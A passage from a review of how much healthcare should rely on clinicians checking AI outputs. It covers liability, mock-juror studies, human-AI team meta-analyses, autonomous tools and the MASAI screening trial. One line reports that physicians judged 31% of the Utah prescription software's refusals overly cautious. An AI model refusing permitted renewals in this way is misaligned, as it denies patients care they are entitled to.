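| **Accuracy cue and traffic light** | One small randomised trial, not yet peer-reviewed | The model's own errors, realistic error rates and misleading green lights |
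| **Referral of uncertain cases** | Mostly arithmetic | Errors the system makes with confidence |
| **Removing low-value alerts** | Indirect; fewer reminders go with higher acceptance | Appropriate responses, not just acceptance rates |
| **Tiering and hard stops** | Moderate for changing what prescribers do | Delays to treatment that a patient needs |
| **Planted errors** | Established in airports; seeded cases have worked in breast-screening research | Safe use in routine care, and whether measuring reviewers improves them |
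| **Caseload limits and protected time** | Legal precedent in cervical screening; no direct trial with AI review | The caseload at which reviewers start to miss more errors |
| **Audit and drift monitoring** | Largely opinion and simulation | Tested methods, and reliable outcomes to compare outputs with |

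## Arguments for and against relying on a clinician's review

Even a hospital that gives its reviewers good tools and enough time has to decide how much to rely on their review. Some authors argue that patients need a clinician to check every output. Others object that this makes clinicians answer for failures they have little power to prevent. A few would let some software act without a clinician checking each case, while experts monitor its results across many patients. These views overlap, since someone who thinks the rules treat clinicians unfairly may still want them to check the outputs.

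### The case for review

A clinician often knows things that the software doesn't. For example, an endocrinologist may know that a patient with a thyroid nodule is 88 and has said she wants no more procedures, which no ultrasound image shows. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, add the statistical argument that software learns from populations, so its accuracy figures can't show whether a particular patient is an exception. A pneumonia detector's false alerts, for instance, look the same as its correct ones.

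This argument is weaker than it seems because clinicians also generalise from past patients, and the uncertainty remains when a person makes the decision. Review helps only if the clinician has extra information or recognises that the case is unusual. Toma and Yusupov's more practical point is that tools do worst on rare presentations, so a hospital that automates the easy cases leaves its clinicians with the hardest cases and less practice on routine ones.

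Clinicians catch some errors. In the Swedish study of ECG printouts, physicians corrected 53 of the machine's 89 mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, people and AI systems make systematically different errors, so each can compensate for the other. But that research used written cases, and the most reliable diagnoses came from groups of several people and several AI systems. A clinic with one busy reviewer can't reproduce that arrangement. Most of the 140 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI, though researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

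Many patients also want a physician to lead the decision, and so do physicians. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which 99% of physicians said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions unsupervised. Physicians have a professional stake in that answer, but patients have good reason to want someone they can question and hold to account, even though that person may still miss the software's errors.

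### Responsibility without control

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and makes doctors "the final guarantors" of systems they can't fully inspect. They point out that emergency departments often use locally built risk scores that no regulator has assessed, and that the generative AI used in primary care is often an unregulated general-purpose product. For such tools, the clinician may be the only safeguard.

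*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, similarly argues that manufacturers of regulated devices have come to rely too heavily on clinician verification, which lets them shift risk from their products to users. If the instructions for scan-reading software require a clinician to confirm every result, the manufacturer can blame a missed cancer on the clinician's failure to check the result.

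The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator with only limited control over a complex system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

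The death at Vanderbilt fits this description only partly, because the nurse who was prosecuted could have read the label on the vial. A radiologist who has to sign 300 AI outputs in a day is a better example, because even a careful radiologist could not check them all.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight legitimises flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of defending its decision to use the software. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting the algorithm. His test would suit a hospital buying a diagnostic tool equally well.

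Defenders of review can reply that hospitals should fix it. The commentary that Duke Health summarises recommends building the conditions for real oversight, such as enough time and authority, into every stage of a system's life, from procurement to decommissioning. Clinicians working under those conditions could fairly carry more responsibility. This is a good reply, but it does not help clinicians until hospitals make those changes.

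The complaint about responsibility also doesn't justify ending the review. If a hospital removed the endocrinologist's check but nobody made the software company liable for a wrong flag, patients would lose a safeguard and might have no one to sue.

### Malpractice when a clinician follows or rejects AI

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and that this caused an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under their reading of American law, these are the cases in which the patient is harmed:

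| The AI recommends | The advice is | The physician | Is the physician likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard care** | Right | Rejects it | Yes |
| **Standard care** | Wrong | Follows it | No |
| **Unusual care** | Right | Rejects it | No |
| **Unusual care** | Wrong | Follows it | Yes |

The legally safest course for a physician is to give standard care whatever the software recommends. AI is then useful mainly for confirming what the physician would have done anyway, and patients don't benefit when the software correctly recommends something unusual. The incentives would change if following a particular tool became part of the standard of care, because physicians would then have to justify rejecting its advice.

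Professional bodies that protect doctors already expect clinicians to review AI outputs. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, has an AI framework that emphasises systems whose outputs a clinician validates and signs off, according to Medical Brief.

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Bruno and colleagues gave 282 participants a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had breached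 the duty of care when the scan was read once, compared with 53% when it was read twice.

The second workflow is a form of cognitive forcing, which did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. It could therefore help the radiologist in court without making the patient any safer, and it takes longer. In an earlier experiment with the same scenario, mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists face growing pressure not to disagree, which may lead to needless scans and biopsies. The cases were hypothetical and had no expert witnesses or cross-examination, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. Radiologists could still have an incentive to agree with the AI if they expect juries to react this way.

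### Whom the public blames

Hospitals have their own reasons to keep a physician visibly involved. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* summarises two studies by Choi and colleagues (2026) of how the public reacts when hospital care injures a patient. The first compared injuries attributed to AI, a doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

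The other study varied the physician's role. The physician either had limited oversight while AI did the main task, reviewed an output that AI had already produced, or combined AI's input with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to say they would complain, when the physician had made an independent assessment.

The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. Elish's argument makes that advice uncomfortable, because a hospital could gain the reputational benefit by advertising a physician's involvement without giving the physician time to do anything. The summary reports blame of the hospital but not of the doctor, so the results don't show whether blame shifted from one to the other.

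### Teams compared with the better partner alone

The strongest quantitative evidence against routine review comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, a standardised measure on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

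| Comparison | Difference in performance, *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| **Team and people alone** | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| **Team and the better of the two alone** | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| **The same, where people were better than AI** | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| **The same, where AI was better than people** | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell and overrule too much correct advice. A reviewer likewise makes the results less accurate than the AI's alone if they change more correct outputs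 than they fix wrong ones.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their results leaned positive, but there were too few experiments to establish a benefit. Across all the systems, results varied enormously around the average, and many of the tasks were not medical.

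*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and attributes the discouraging average result to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. If so, clinicians who use a tool for years might do better than participants who use it for an hour. But they would need to learn when they were wrong, and an endocrinologist who overrides a flag may not learn that for years.

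The clinical evidence is consistent with Vaccaro's average. Liu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Fitton (2025), *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI improved clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, puts the gain over clinicians alone at seven percentage points and says that fewer than half of the teams beat both. Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the output together than when they judged first, which is another argument against cognitive forcing. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform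 the models alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician in the loop will probably make the AI's performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.

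Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. In another of their studies, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two co-authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Better diagnosis also may not lead to better treatment outcomes. The Hindustan Times piece mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

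These comparisons also assume that someone knows whether the clinician or the model is better. An experimenter can work this out afterwards from an answer key, but a hospital has to know it beforehand, for its own patients. The Epic Sepsis Model was already widely used when testing showed that it performed much worse than expected.

### Systems designed to work without case-by-case review

Price, the law professor who co-wrote the 2019 liability paper, accepts that medical AI needs oversight but thinks individual clinicians should not provide most of it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that clinicians lack the expertise and time. Hospitals could test tools themselves, but smaller and poorer ones often lack the staff and rely on their clinicians instead.

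In the short term, Price would give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to show that a system is safe with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. He adds that a tool that needs a specialist to check it is of little use where there are no specialists. A tool that worked safely without one could extend care to those places.

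The main objection is that auditing a sample protects future patients better than present ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 30 of them wrong, and auditors check a random 10%. On average, they will find three errors. They may learn enough to stop or repair the system, but the other 27 patients will already have received the wrong decision. Price's approach therefore suits tasks in which a single error does limited harm or can be reversed quickly.

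In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and recommends that the primary care clinic either refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. In the pivotal trial (Abràmoff et al., 2018), which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

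IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, missed about one affected patient in eight, although repeating the test each year gives it another chance to detect the disease. The FDA limited the system to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it doesn't check for other eye diseases or choose a treatment. The FDA has since authorised competing products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. IDx-DR's developer has said it carries malpractice insurance for the system's performance, which puts liability with the company that controls the software.

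UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician first approves a plan that sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings by voice or text, and the software calculates each dose within those limits without the clinician approving it. A language model handles the conversation, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires any later modification to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

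FDA cleared UpDoc as equivalent to an earlier product, d-Nav, based on usability tests and software documentation. The clearance summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". In a 2023 trial of a voice-based predecessor, patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, versus more than 56 under standard care, but the trial had only 32 participants. FDA posted the clearance in December 2025, and the company launched the product publicly on 25 June 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026).

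**Prescription renewals in Utah.** In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, checks for interactions and refers problems to a clinician. In the full design, it sends an approved renewal straight to the pharmacy for $4.

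About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal, although it is often described as autonomous. In the next phase, the company would check 10% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 31% of the software's refusals overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more.

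The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a fainting spell, neither reviewer would necessarily know. In May the state's regulator examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The state has also begun an independent review.

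Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April it called for its immediate suspension. The regulator has since set up a working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team had found vulnerabilities that someone might exploit to misuse the system.

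### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that a health service can safely reduce human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

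Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Radiologists still found more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women), and the false-positive rate barely differed.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them would never have caused harm. The main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. These include cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues reported the result in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

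| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% just met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was acceptably safe on this measure but did not establish whether it prevents interval cancers.

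The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 65 higher, although the groups were almost the same size. Some of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have surfaced later, and others may have been harmless. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity, and later screening rounds should help to separate them.

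### Why MASAI does not justify unplanned cuts

In the MASAI trial, researchers removed second readings according to a written rule, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

A hospital that leaves a post vacant also reduces human reading, but it does so by giving the remaining radiologists longer lists and less time for each case. MASAI reduced the number of readings and did not test whether radiologists could safely do the remaining ones faster. An overworked reviewer also skips checks when time runs short, rather than where a risk score suggests that a check adds least. A department that has already adopted MASAI's method has no second reader on most mammograms to catch what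 a rushed first reader misses.

An unplanned cut also has no control group. A service that screened 10,000 women a year would expect about 17 interval cancers. If rushed reading raised that by 20%, there would be three or four more, well within year-to-year chance variation. The Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to rule out an increase of that size.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. In it, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that getting started in principle only requires adding the software to existing systems. But she told ecancer that services should use tested tools and monitor them continuously, because the effects may differ between regions and change over time.
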